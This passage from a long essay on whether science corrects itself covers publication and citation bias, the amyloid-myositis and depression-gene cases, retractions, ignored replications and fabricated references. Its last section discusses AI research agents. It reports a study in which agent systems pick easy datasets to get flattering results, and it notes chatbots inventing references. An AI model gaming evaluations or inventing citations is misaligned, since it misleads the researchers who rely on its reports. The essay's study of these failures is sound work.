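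Suppose that tests have α = 0.25 and β = 0.2, and that this time readers know both figures. Laboratories publish only a tenth of their negative results, below the break-even rate of 0.29, so 77 percent of the published tests of a false claim are positive. Starting from even odds, a community that accepts claims at 90 percent belief will accept the false claim about 92 percent of the time, and one that requires 99.9 percent belief will accept it more than 99 percent of the time.

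This is because a lax standard leaves more to luck. The first community sometimes rejects the claim after only two negative results at the start. The second community needs a longer run of evidence, over which the upward drift almost always outweighs the chance negative results. Lax standards help here only because they make the community pay less attention to misleading evidence, and Nissen and colleagues do not recommend them. They argue that more of the same evidence cannot fix a bias in what gets published, just as more draws could not correct the biased sample from Peirce's urn.

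### When failures become interesting

Nissen and colleagues also found grounds for hope. Editors like surprises, and a negative result is surprising when everyone believes the claim. They therefore let the publication rate rise with belief, from a baseline ρ_b when nobody believes the claim to 1 when everybody does:

ρ₀ = ρ_b + *q*(1 − ρ_b)

With a baseline of 0.05, laboratories publish about half of their negative results when belief in a claim stands at 50 percent, and 90 percent of them when belief reaches 90 percent. They therefore publish a growing share of the evidence against a false claim as it nears acceptance, and in many scenarios the community accepts far fewer false claims. It still accepts some, particularly when standards are so lax that one or two lucky results are enough.

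Something like this may have happened in evolutionary ecology. Early papers on whether body symmetry makes animals more attractive to mates all reported strong associations, and negative findings became more common once the idea was established. But Nissen and colleagues write that, in their experience, negative results and even corrections of blatant errors rarely appear in journals as prestigious as those that published the original claims. If few people see these papers, publishing them may not be enough to correct a false claim.

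### Which assumptions matter

The assumption that readers ignore publication bias matters much more than the starting belief, which makes little difference unless the tests are poor and the standards are lax. Bruner and Holman's statisticians, who estimate how many studies are missing and adjust for them, would draw better conclusions from the same journals, although they would have to guess at ρ₀.

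The model also assumes that positive results can only point one way. If journals are equally willing to publish that a gene raises or lowers the risk of a disease, chance findings will go in both directions, and a meta-analysis will show that they cancel out. The mechanism therefore requires a field where researchers are already looking for a particular answer. Real researchers may also lose interest in a claim that keeps producing conflicting results, whereas the simulated community always continues until it accepts or rejects the claim. The community will also reject more false claims if it takes less evidence to reject a claim than to accept it.

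The model assumes that each claim stands alone, which is its most relevant assumption for the argument from use. In reality, facts are connected, and Nissen and colleagues expect a false fact to conflict with others until the field has to reconsider it, at which point a refutation is worth publishing. This is the argument from use, applied after acceptance instead of before. They do not model this process, and it works only if the false fact makes a visible difference somewhere. Researchers worked on mislabelled cells for decades without the error making such a difference.

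They also limit their conclusions to facts of modest importance that rest on a dozen or two studies. The claim that smoking causes cancer rests on far more evidence, and it held up even though well-funded opponents had every reason to publish negative results.

### Amyloid in diseased muscle

Readers in the model see every published result. The neurologist Steven Greenberg examined research on sporadic inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, where negative results had been published but hardly anyone mentioned them. Many researchers believed that patients' muscle fibres produce β-amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that it damages the fibres. This belief guided treatment trials.

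Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced the belief by collecting every statement of it. A search of the medical database PubMed found 766 articles that might discuss the protein or its precursors in muscle disease, and 242 of them addressed the claim. Greenberg recorded each statement and the papers it cited, then drew a network with papers as points and 675 citations as arrows between them. Greenberg classified each paper as a source of primary data, a review, a report on an animal or cell model, or something else, and each citation as supportive, neutral or critical. A colleague checked 17 percent of the papers, including all those with primary data.

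Ten papers reported primary data on whether the claim was true. Four supported it, all from one laboratory. Greenberg judged them technically weak, partly because they lacked counts of affected fibres. The other six weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of these, independent laboratories examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres. Two more of the six, from the same laboratory as the supportive papers, reported that the precursor molecules also appeared in regenerating muscle in other diseases, so their presence was weak evidence about this disease.

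The four supportive papers received 94 percent of the 214 citations to these ten papers, or about 50 each. The six critical papers received about two each. Greenberg calls this citation bias. The laboratory behind the supportive papers also neglected its own critical results, so the bias was not a prejudice against particular scientists. The laboratory never cited one of these results, although it cited other primary data on β-amyloid 104 times.

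By a rough calculation, if readers learned of results mainly through citations, they were about 4 percent as likely to encounter a given critical paper as a given supportive one. In Nissen and colleagues' model, the effect resembles a publication rate of 0.04, which is below all three break-even rates in the table, even though the critical results had been published.

### Amplification and invention

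The claim also spread through papers that contained no data about it. Greenberg calls this amplification and measured it by counting citation paths, the chains that lead from one paper to another through their references. A review that cites four data papers and is cited by 50 later papers adds 200 paths without adding any data. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while the number of supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The critical view ended with 21 citations and 28 paths. Four reviews by one research group lay on 95 percent of all paths.

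No paper tried to rebut the critical data. Most authors probably did not know about them, because no review mentioned them. An author who trusts a review has little reason to search for experiments it leaves out.

Other distortions created support that had never existed. Greenberg groups most of them under the name invention:

- Hypothesis became fact. One paper suggested that amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it for the statement that the deposits do come before other damage.
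- References led nowhere. The idea that amyloid comes first appeared in 27 papers with 37 supporting citations, and nine of those citations pointed to papers that did not discuss the timing at all.
- Conference abstracts passed for papers. Seven papers cited abstracts as if they were full articles, so readers would assume that methods and data were available.

Greenberg separately describes a fourth distortion, citation diversion, in which papers misreport what a cited study found. One laboratory had found none of the protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited this result as confirming the claim. Ten years later, 7,848 citation paths supporting the claim ran through those three citations.

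Greenberg found the same habits in grant proposals. He used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain nine successful proposals from the US National Institutes of Health, and eight contained citation bias or invention. One justified its focus on amyloid by describing the protein's accumulation as an early event, although neither paper it cited had established this.

Greenberg did not test whether the claim was true, so the network shows only that the field was more confident than its evidence justified. A defender of the claim could also dispute which papers count as critical, since Greenberg made most of those judgements alone. But when he corrected the bias in a simulation, by adding citations to the critical papers wherever authors had cited comparable supportive ones, five of the six neglected papers gained as much authority as the supportive papers. An even-handed reader would have found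 the question open, as some researchers did. In 2015, Benveniste, Stenzel and colleagues argued in *Amyloid deposits and inflammatory infiltrates in sporadic inclusion body myositis* that inflammation comes before the amyloid.

The amount of work that relied on the claim is troubling for the argument from use. Seventeen papers used the claim to justify animal or cell models in which scientists made muscle overproduce the amyloid precursor. These experiments could succeed whether or not patients' muscles overproduce it, and other authors then cited the models as further support for the claim.

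### A gene for depression

A much larger field grew around a gene called SLC6A4, which helps carry the chemical messenger serotonin into brain cells. Yong (2019) recounts in *A Waste of 1,000 Research Papers* that European researchers reported in 1996 that a less active version of the gene was more common among 454 people with mood disorders than among 570 people without them. Sequencing was expensive, so scientists studied "candidate genes" that seemed likely to matter, and serotonin had already been linked to mood. Researchers published at least 450 papers on the gene over two decades, according to a count that the Center for Genetics and Society republished.

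Attempts to repeat the finding gave inconsistent results. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that people with the short version of 5-HTTLPR, a stretch of DNA that helps control the gene, were up to twice as likely to become depressed after stressful events or childhood abuse, but were at no greater risk without such stress. This would explain the inconsistent results, since earlier studies had ignored stress. By 2018 their paper had over 8,000 citations.

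The new hypothesis was reasonable but much easier to confirm by accident. Researchers could choose among kinds of stress, measures of depression and subgroups of people, and each combination gave them another chance of a fluke. Laramie Duncan and Matthew Keller reviewed 103 studies of this type, on various genes, from 2000 to 2009. Half of the studies had 345 participants or fewer. Ninety-six percent of the novel findings were significant, compared with 27 percent of the replication attempts, and the failed replications had larger samples than the successful ones.

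Journals did publish negative results on 5-HTTLPR and stress. De Vries, Roest and colleagues (2016), in *Citation bias and selective focus on positive findings in the literature*, classified 73 studies as 24 positive, 38 negative and 11 unclear. Yet the readers in Nissen and colleagues' model would have believed the claim. If they started from even odds and assumed honest tests with 80 percent power, 24 positive and 38 negative results would put the odds at about 1,500 to 1 in favour of the claim, because a false claim should have produced only about three positive results in 62.

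Real readers also had trouble recognizing the negative studies. Of the 38 negative studies, 22 had abstracts that were at least partly positive, often because they emphasized another result. Negative studies with positive abstracts averaged 82 citations from papers outside the 73 studies, while those with negative abstracts averaged 42. Positive studies received 68 percent of these outside citations. Excluding Caspi's paper, they received 45 percent and negative studies received 39 percent. Specialists were more balanced, citing negative studies nearly in proportion to their number.

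A published reply, *Bias in the measurement of bias* (2016), objected that four of the team's methodological choices had skewed these results, and that the vast majority of the papers disclosed mixed or negative findings. The objection has some force, because the two people who classified the studies' outcomes agreed only moderately before they discussed their differences. But similar problems appeared in research on whether the same DNA variant affects the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion. *Citation distortions in the literature on the serotonin transporter linked polymorphic region* reports that the evidence for this effect weakened over time, but belief in it did not seem to weaken as much.

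### Meta-analyses that disagreed

*Individual biological sensitivity to environmental influences* lists meta-analyses with conflicting results on whether the gene interacts with stress. Two, covering 5 and 14 studies, found no interaction. One covering 81 studies found an interaction that chance alone would produce less than once in a million times. A later one, with 51,449 participants, found a small effect. Taylor and Munafò (2016), in *Triangulating meta-analyses*, used this literature to show how strongly a meta-analysis's result can depend on the analysts' choices.

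Discover's *Revenge Of The Depression Gene* describes a positive meta-analysis in which most studies found a link but the three largest found none, a classic sign of publication bias. The researchers who did the meta-analysis replied that overturning their conclusion would take more than 700 unpublished negative studies. But a literature can be false without hundreds of hidden studies if researchers can find a positive result by reanalysing the data they already have.

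A large group of researchers therefore agreed to analyse their original data together, under a plan they published beforehand. Moffitt and Caspi (2014), in *Bias in a protocol for a meta-analysis of 5-HTTLPR, stress, and depression*, welcomed the advance publication but objected to part of the plan, and in particular wanted the group to include studies with fewer than 300 participants. In 2017 the group reported that it had found no support for the interaction in data on 38,802 people. Dryden (2017), reporting the result for Washington University, noted that about 100 other studies had by then examined the gene, stress and depression.

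### The test of 2019

Defenders could still argue that large studies measure stress and depression too crudely, or that other candidate genes had better support. In 2019 a team of geneticists answered both points in the study that prompted Yong's article. They identified 18 genes, each linked to depression in at least ten papers, registered their main analyses in advance, and examined samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. They tried several definitions of depression and kinds of hardship, from childhood abuse to poverty.

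As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely associated with depression than other genes. Two individual results were faint exceptions, but neither involved SLC6A4. Childhood trauma raised the odds of depression by a factor of 1.66, so the questionnaires could evidently detect a real risk. The short version of 5-HTTLPR did not noticeably change that risk. The team also simulated extremely bad measurement, in which a coin toss decided half the diagnoses and half the reports of trauma. Even then, a sample of this size would almost certainly have revealed an effect large enough for the earlier, small studies to detect. The team concluded that the positive findings for these genes had been false positives.

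New technology did much to correct the error. Once scientists could cheaply scan the whole genome in very large samples, they found that individual variants have tiny effects on depression, which made the large effects in small studies hard to believe. To that extent, ordinary progress exposed the error, as the argument from use predicts. But the researchers who ran the scans were looking for genes in another way. Those who built on the candidate genes had spent about two decades getting mixed results that they could interpret as progress, and it took dedicated tests to rule out the remaining explanations.

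Researchers have since lost some interest in the variant. Replication Index's *The 5-HTTLPR Debacle* (2022) found that most significant results on it come from articles published before 2015. Of 262 later test results, 61 percent were significant, although a statistical model suggested that only 38 percent would have been if researchers had reported everything. But *A review of the relationship between the SLC6A4 gene and mental disorders* (Yuan, Qing and colleagues, 2025) covered 84 studies and called for more research with large samples from several ethnic groups. The review includes disorders such as schizophrenia, which the 2019 study did not test. For depression, the geneticists had already advised their colleagues to abandon the candidate genes.

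## Retractions, corrections and what readers do afterwards

After researchers expose a false finding, others still have to stop relying on it. Premise 5 of the argument from use holds that they do so soon enough to limit the harm. Specialists may hear about the error from each other, but newcomers and people in other fields mostly depend on what the journals print.

### How journals correct a paper

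A journal can tell readers about a problem in several ways.

| Route | Effect | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Comment or letter | A critic's objections appear in the journal, often with the authors' reply | The editor |
| Correction (erratum or corrigendum) | A notice fixes a mistake but leaves the paper standing | The authors usually ask for it and the editor approves it |
| Expression of concern | A notice warns of possible problems, often while an investigation continues | The editor |
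| Retraction | A notice tells readers not to rely on the paper, which normally stays online | The authors or the editor |
| Removal | The paper disappears from the publisher's website | The publisher |

Most large publishers belong to the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE). It advises editors to consider a retraction when they have clear evidence that the findings are unreliable, whether through misconduct or a major error. That leaves editors a lot of discretion. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, compared 46,087 retractions from 1997 to early 2026. Elsevier had retracted about 4 of every 10,000 research papers and PLoS about 27. The Association for Computing Machinery, which describes its threshold for retraction as "extremely high", had retracted 354 papers. Of these, 348 were retracted over compromised peer review, nearly all in one quarter of 2021, and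 none for plagiarism or misconduct. A low rate could mean that a publisher prints better papers or that it is slower to act on bad ones.

Retraction notices can be uninformative. The engineering society IEEE gave little or no reason for 9,526 of its 10,094 retractions. Someone who relied on one measurement in such a paper can't tell from the notice whether that measurement was the problem.

### Obstacles for critics

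In 2014, David Allison read a paper on how fast food affects children's weight and noticed that its mathematical model overestimated the effects more than tenfold. He and his colleagues wrote to the editor, and months later the authors retracted the paper. In *A tragedy of errors*, Allison and colleagues (2016) call this successful correction unrepresentative. They tried to get more than 25 serious errors corrected, then stopped because the work took too much of their time.

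Critics often could not find out where to send a concern. Many editors were unable or unwilling to act quickly, and some journals were reluctant to retract a paper even after acknowledging that an error invalidated it. There was no standard way to request the raw data. Some journals asked critics to pay to publish their letters, with fees of roughly $1,700 and $2,100.

Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2022), in *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines*, examined the policies of 330 leading journals, 15 in each of 22 disciplines. Only 63 percent accepted critiques of papers they had published. Of those, 67 percent limited the length and 32 percent set a deadline, according to Times Higher Education's *World’s top journals ‘limiting critiques’*. The median limits were 1,000 words and 12 weeks after publication, and the strictest were 175 words and two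 weeks. Clinical medicine had the most active culture of criticism but the tightest rules, with medians of 400 words and four weeks. Hardwicke thinks the limits are partly left over from print, when space was scarce.

The deadlines are a particular problem for the argument from use. Bayer's scientists usually needed six to twelve months to find out whether a published result would hold up. At that pace, a laboratory that began building on a finding the day it appeared would still miss a 12-week deadline. Most critics who can meet it are people who spot a mistake by reading the paper. Other critics can write a separate paper, but readers of the original may never come across it.

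Critiques were rare even at the journals that accepted them. Hardwicke and colleagues found critiques of 39 (1.9 percent) of 2,066 randomly sampled articles from 2018. Most of the other articles may have had no serious errors, or none that interested anyone. In 41 of 44 replies to critiques, authors maintained that their conclusions had not changed.

Critics may also fear lawsuits. In 2023 the Harvard professor Francesca Gino sued her university and the three behavioural scientists behind the blog Data Colada for $25 million, after the bloggers reported evidence of falsified data in papers she had co-written. Gino denied falsifying anything. A judge dismissed the defamation claims in 2024, but by then colleagues had spent a year raising money for the bloggers' defence. Even critics who avoid legal trouble get little credit, since a published comment helps a career much less than a new paper.

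### Authors who doubt their own work

Authors know more than anyone about how they got a result, so they are well placed to correct it. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer and colleagues, 2021) presents statements from 13 psychologists explaining why they had lost confidence in one of their own published findings. It also reports a survey of 315 researchers from various disciplines, 44% of whom said they had lost confidence in at least one of their findings. Few of them had made this public. The respondents chose to take part, so the figure may not hold for scientists in general. Even a much lower figure would mean many authors privately doubt findings that their readers still trust.

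An author who asks for a retraction may have to wait. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026), a weekly digest from a website that tracks retractions, noted in November that Elsevier was still investigating a case a year after plagiarism was alleged and an author requested a retraction.

### How long retractions take

Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, examined 107 million works published between 1992 and 2021. The median delay between publication and retraction was about 21 years for retracted papers from 1992 and about two years for those from the last decade of the period.

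The improvement is partly an artefact of the data ending in October 2025. A retracted paper from 2020 can't have a delay of more than about five years, while one from 1992 can have a delay of 33. The median delay for recent papers will grow as editors retract more of them.

The median delay before retraction also differs between publishers. Oppenlaender found that it was 41 days at IEEE, 558 days at Elsevier and 1,568 days, or 4.3 years, at PLoS. Hardly anyone will have had time to use a paper retracted after 41 days, but four years is long enough for a doctoral student to base a whole thesis on a paper that is later retracted.

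### Why a rising count is ambiguous

*Mapping Academic Integrity* (Zhou, Lou and colleagues, 2025) reports that journals issued more than 14,000 retraction notices in 2023, a record, then more than 10,000 in 2024 and more than 9,000 in 2025. The Spanish database RetractBASE gives lower totals but also shows a decline. Its *2025 insights* reports 6,844 notices in 2025, 18.5 percent fewer than in 2024, though some recent retractions may be missing.

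Yearly totals depend heavily on when publishers finish large investigations. Hindawi, an open-access publisher owned by Wiley, accounts for a quarter of the retractions in Oppenlaender's data, because its journals had published thousands of papers from paper mills. The journal *Heliyon* retracted 620 articles in 2025, up from 24 the year before. Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026) reports 119 retractions by a single journal in October 2026. A fall in the total after 2023 therefore doesn't mean papers have become more reliable.

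Venturini and colleagues avoid some of this noise by calculating the share of each year's papers that were later retracted. By October 2025, journals had retracted 0.12 percent of the papers published in 2021. From publication year 1992 to 2021, this share doubled about every 5.6 years.

The share of papers that are retracted can rise because serious errors become more common or because journals catch a larger fraction of them. Suppose 1 percent of papers deserve retraction and journals retract one in twenty of those, or 5 of every 10,000 papers published. That figure would rise to 20 if four times as many papers deserved retraction, or if journals caught one in five of the bad papers.

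Ivan Oransky, who co-founded Retraction Watch, favours the second explanation, that detection has improved. In Bradford's *Rising Retraction Rates*, he compares the rise to what happens when doctors start screening for a cancer and find many more cases. More people now look for bad papers, and they have software that compares images and text. He regards the growing number of retractions as a good sign, although he expects AI to make fraud worse. Venturini and colleagues take the shorter delays as a sign of faster detection but acknowledge that their data cannot separate the two causes. To separate them, someone would have to apply the same test to papers from every year, whether or not anyone had complained about them.

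### Arsenic life

One well-known paper stayed in the journal *Science* for 15 years, although most specialists had rejected it within two. In December 2010, Felisa Wolfe-Simon and colleagues described GFAJ-1, a bacterium from Mono Lake, a salty, arsenic-rich lake in California. All known life needs phosphorus, which forms part of the backbone of DNA. The team reported that GFAJ-1 could grow on arsenic instead and build it into its DNA.

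Critics immediately argued that the growth medium contained enough phosphate to keep the bacteria alive and that the team had not purified the DNA properly. Chemists added that DNA with arsenic in its backbone should fall apart in water within a second. When the paper appeared in print in 2011, *Science* published eight critical comments and the team's reply alongside it.

Two teams then tested the claim with the same bacterium. Reaves and colleagues, in *Absence of arsenate in DNA from arsenate-grown GFAJ-1 cells* (2012), grew it with plenty of arsenic and little phosphate, and purified its DNA. The DNA did not break up in water, and they found no arsenic bound into it. The second team, in Zurich, found that GFAJ-1 tolerates arsenic extremely well but still needs phosphorus. Both teams set out to check the claim, so the case supports dedicated replication rather than the view that errors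 come to light when people try to build on them.

*Science* published both studies in 2012 but neither corrected nor retracted the original paper. When asked why, a spokeswoman for the journal's publisher said that ideally the authors should initiate a correction, according to Science News' *Arsenic-based life gets even more toxic*. The authors stood by their work. The journal's editors at the time retracted papers only when data had been manipulated or the authors reported a problem, and the editors did not suspect misconduct in this case.

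*Science* reconsidered its "arsenic life" paper after a *New York Times* reporter asked about it in 2024, according to Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts ‘arsenic life’ paper* (2025). The editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, retracted the paper in July 2025. He wrote that the journal's standards had expanded and that retraction is now appropriate if a paper's experiments do not support its key conclusions, even without fraud. In a separate blog post, he and a colleague explained that the results were based on contamination.

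Most of the authors signed a letter of protest. They argued that disputes about how well evidence supports a conclusion are a normal part of science, and that scientists should settle them, not a journal. One of them, Ariel Anbar, said that *Science* had never clearly told the authors what the error was. He said the journal had first cited the 2012 studies, and the authors had pointed out how those studies differed from the original conditions. The complaint about contamination dated from 2011, and the authors believed they had answered it then. Anbar warned that journals would have to retract half the literature if they retracted papers over disputed interpretations.

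Anbar has a point about interpretations, because a careful paper can reach a conclusion that later evidence overturns, and a retraction would wrongly suggest that readers should never have trusted its data. But the biologist David Sanders, who had long called for the retraction, said that the evidence in this paper had never supported its conclusions. COPE's guidelines also allow retractions for honest error. Bruce Alberts, the editor-in-chief in 2010, asked why the authors had not done the obvious experiments to answer their critics in the years since. He wants journals to retract clearly incorrect papers much more often, to save other scientists wasted effort.

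The editors have the better argument, but they could have made it in 2012. They retracted the paper in 2025 because their policy had changed and journalists kept asking about it. Thorp has no plans to review other papers that have drawn published critiques, so an equally flawed paper may well stay unretracted if no reporter asks about it.

Whether the delay did much harm is less clear. Sunil Laxman, a microbiologist who opposed the retraction, regarded the matter as settled once other groups had studied the bacterium. Khedkar, in *Retraction of Controversial Arsenic-Life Paper Stirs Debate Among Scientists*, quotes him as saying that science had already corrected itself. The paper had 326 citations by 2025, some of them from the published criticisms. Rosie Redfield, a microbiologist who criticized the paper from the start, agreed that nearly everyone knew it was mistaken but still wanted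 it retracted for the sake of newcomers. The correction took less than two years for specialists, but for almost fifteen years a newcomer who found only the original paper had no retraction notice to warn them.

### Citations after a retraction

In *Governing Knowledge in the Scientific Community*, Furman, Jensen and Murray (2012) compared retracted biomedical papers with similar unretracted papers and found that retraction reduced annual citations by about 65 percent.

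Articles that still cite a retracted paper rarely mention the retraction. In *Continued Use of Retracted Papers* (2021), Hsiao and Schneider examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction. Only 722 of them, or 5.4 percent, said that the paper had been retracted. Some authors had probably submitted their articles before the notice appeared, but Hsiao and Schneider found that retraction did not change how authors wrote about the papers.

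As a rough example using these figures, suppose a paper would receive 20 citations a year for ten years, but the journal retracts it after two. It would have 40 citations by then. If the rate then fell by 65 percent, to 7 a year, the paper would gain another 56 over the next eight years, and about three of those would mention the retraction. More than half of its citations would come after the retraction, even though the retraction greatly reduced the citation rate.

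Retracted findings also spread beyond journals. Oppenlaender cites studies that found them in policy documents and on social media.

### Citations after a failed replication

Most false findings are never retracted, because a failed replication is not normally a reason to retract a paper. The original authors may have done nothing wrong. Readers therefore have to find the replication themselves and decide what to make of it.

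In *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (2022), von Hippel tracked citations of 98 psychology articles from 2008, after a large replication project had tested a finding from each in 2015. A failed replication reduced later citations by only 5 to 9 percent compared with a successful one, and the difference was not statistically significant. Fewer than 3 percent of the papers that cited the original articles also cited the replication project.

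That study may understate how much readers respond to failed replications, because the project reported all its replications in one article. A psychologist could have read about the overall failure rate without learning that a particular finding had failed to replicate. In *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (2021), Hardwicke and a different group of colleagues avoided this problem by choosing four well-known findings, each of which many laboratories had jointly failed to reproduce in a separate, prominent study. Favourable citations of the original findings declined slightly and unfavourable ones increased slightly. Most of the later articles that cited an original finding did not cite the replication. Among those that cited both and still treated the finding favourably, only about half defended it against the new evidence.

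Economists do no better by this measure. Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2025), in *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, studied replications that the *American Economic Review* had published as comments on its own papers between 2010 and 2020. Economists barely cited the comments, and even comments that identified substantial problems had no detectable effect on citations of the original papers. The original authors and their critics often disagreed about whether the main contribution still held, so economists who kept citing a paper were not necessarily ignoring a clear refutation.

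### What citations say about belief

A defender of the argument from use can object that these studies measure the wrong thing, because researchers can stop relying on a false finding, as premise 5 requires, while still citing it. Over half of the references in Teplitskiy and colleagues' survey had little influence on the research that cited them. A psychologist may cite a famous experiment out of habit without planning a new study around it. Researchers stopped using the mislabelled JCA-1 cells eight years after the error came out, though hardly any later papers mentioned it. The bibliometrics researcher Mark Hanson told Bradford that, with bad papers in general, "the community just moves on" and retractions don't achieve much, although he would like journals to attach a warning to unreliable papers.

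McDiarmid and colleagues (2021) found direct evidence that psychologists change their minds. In *Psychologists Update Their Beliefs About Effect Sizes After Replication Studies*, they asked research psychologists how strong they thought various effects were, before and after large projects tested those effects. The psychologists revised their beliefs in the direction of the new results, by about as much as they had predicted. They did not become more critical of a replication when its result contradicted their beliefs. But they revised those beliefs less than Bayes' rule would require if they trusted the replications.

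These psychologists had seen the replication results, while most readers of a journal article have not. The studies suggest that stubbornness is a smaller problem than ignorance. Researchers adjust their beliefs when they learn that a finding has failed to replicate, but the original paper does not mention the failure. Premise 5 therefore depends on premise 4, since a published failure that few people notice has much the same effect as one that a drug company withholds.

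Von Hippel therefore recommends that journals require authors to cite replications alongside the original findings, and that search engines give replications more prominence. Some reference-management programs already flag retracted papers. A similar flag for failed replications would be harder to design, because somebody would have to decide what counts as a failure.

### References to papers that do not exist

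The argument that science moves on without formal corrections applies least well to recent errors, because specialists have not had time to learn which papers to avoid. In a May 2026 letter in *The Lancet*, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues reported searching 2.5 million biomedical papers for references to articles that do not exist, a type of error that has become much more common.

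The papers came from an open-access collection and had appeared between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. For each reference, the team's software looked up the identifier in public databases and compared the title on record with the title in the reference.
2. It flagged references whose titles did not match, then filtered out harmless differences, such as abbreviated titles.
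3. It searched for the remaining titles in four databases, including Google Scholar.
4. If a title appeared in none of them, the team classed the reference as fabricated. If the title existed but had the wrong identifier, they classed it as an ordinary mistake.

Of 97.1 million references that the team could verify, 4,046 were fabricated, and they appeared in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one such reference rose steeply:

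| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The team applied the same test to every year, so better detection can't explain the rise, although it might explain a rise in retractions. The sharpest increase began in mid-2024, about when papers written with the help of AI chatbots, which sometimes invent plausible references, would have started to appear in large numbers. But the team could not determine the cause, and paper mills or changes in which journals the collection covers may have contributed.

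The software's precision was 91 percent, so about 9 percent of the references it classed as fabricated were probably genuine. But the true number of fabricated references could be higher, because the team left out references without an identifier in the medical database PubMed and, as Practical Neurology points out, did not estimate how many fabricated ones it had missed.

Most of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, which may not matter to their conclusions. Others had many more. In a 2025 paper on a surgical technique, 18 of 30 references named real urologists and had plausible titles and dates, but the articles did not exist. Review articles were more likely than other papers to contain fabricated references, which is worrying because doctors rely on reviews to summarize the evidence. An invented reference also doesn't make later work fail. If a review cites an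 imaginary trial in support of a treatment, another author can repeat the claim even though the trial never took place.

This should be one of the easiest errors to correct, because an editor can search for the title in a few minutes, without repeating an experiment or arguing about contamination. But when the team did its audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4 percent of the papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland, where one member of the team works. They had acted on about 45 papers.

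Publishers have a partial excuse, because the rate rose so quickly that many of the papers must have been recent, and retractions typically take about two years. Publishers may also not have known about the references until Topaz and colleagues found them. The team wants publishers to check every reference before peer review, screen papers already in print, and correct or retract those whose conclusions are affected. Journal editors have also published fake references. In November 2026 a publisher retracted an editorial by the editors of an education journal because it contained them, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026).

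## AI systems building on AI-generated findings

In the cases so far, people did the work that could have exposed an error. AI research agents, which carry out research steps from hypothesis to written paper with little human help, now do some of that work, and the findings they build on may also come from AI. For the argument from use to hold here, an agent's work must fail when it relies on a false finding (premise 2), and the agent or its supervisor must trace the failure to that finding (premise 3).

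AI agents have an advantage over the immunologists and cell biologists whom Peterson and Panofsky interviewed, because most of the agents' experiments run entirely on computers and so have low task uncertainty. Agents don't have to spend a year learning to find the same cell twice, and rerunning an earlier experiment with the same code and data takes little more than computing time. If the rerun doesn't reproduce the result, that should be strong evidence against it.

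### How an agent uses earlier work

The AI Scientist, a system that does machine learning research, is a well-documented example (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*). It proposes ideas, searches a database of papers, and discards ideas that are too similar to published ones. One version then starts from a code template that reproduces a well-known algorithm, and another writes its own starting code. The system tries many variations, and the best result at each stage becomes the starting point for the next. When it writes up the results, it searches the database again, over 20 rounds, for papers to cite.

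These uses differ in how likely they are to expose an error. If the template code is broken, the experiment may crash or give absurd results. Papers that the system retrieves only to check whether its idea is new, or adds as references afterwards, have no effect on the experiment. Such references resemble the 42 percent of references that human researchers in Teplitskiy and colleagues' survey had found only at a late stage.

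Agents also use published work through their training, because the language models that run them learned from text that includes scientific papers. A claim learned this way can influence a hypothesis without any search or citation. If the claim is false and the resulting experiment fails, nobody can follow a reference back to it, so premise 3 is especially weak for this kind of use.

The AI Scientist's papers go to an Automated Reviewer, which combines five AI-written reviews into a decision. Yamada and colleagues tested it on papers submitted to a leading conference in 2025, and it predicted the conference's decisions about as well as human reviewers predict each other's. But it accepted 52 percent of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17 percent for human reviewers in an earlier experiment. This leniency makes it a poor safeguard if other agents build on the papers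 it accepts.

### Errors along a chain

Suppose each step in a chain of research has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, and nobody checks anything. The steps could be parts of one project, or papers that each rely on the one before. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten steps in a ten-step chain are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. For twenty steps, it is about 36 percent. If a check at each step catches and fixes four out of five errors, the error rate falls to 1 percent per step, and the chance that all ten steps are right rises to about 90 percent.

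The first figure is too pessimistic if some errors become obvious, as when a program crashes, or if some wrong steps don't affect the conclusion. The second is too optimistic if the checker tends to miss the kinds of errors the agent makes.

The same problem limits the value of a second checker. Suppose two checkers each miss 20 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. Now suppose the second checker repeats 80 percent of the first's misses for a common reason, such as having learned from the same text, and has an independent 20 percent chance of missing each of the rest. Both then miss 0.2 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), or about 17 percent. If the common reason affects every copy of the checker, at least 16 percent of errors will go undetected no matter how many copies are used. The same kind of shared error let misidentified cells pass from one cancer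 laboratory to another.

### Four bad practices in two systems

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for errors that readers of an AI-written paper would be unlikely to notice. They tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist. They invented a task so that neither system could rely on memorized answers. In it, a hidden rule accepts or rejects strings of coloured shapes, and the system has to develop a method for predicting which strings the rule will accept.

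Machine learning researchers normally fit a method to training data, use validation data to choose between versions, and keep separate test data for a single final measurement. Luo and colleagues tested for four ways of getting a flattering result:

| Bad practice | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy datasets | Offer 20 datasets of varying difficulty | Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four listed; The AI Scientist favoured easy ones when it could see previous best scores |
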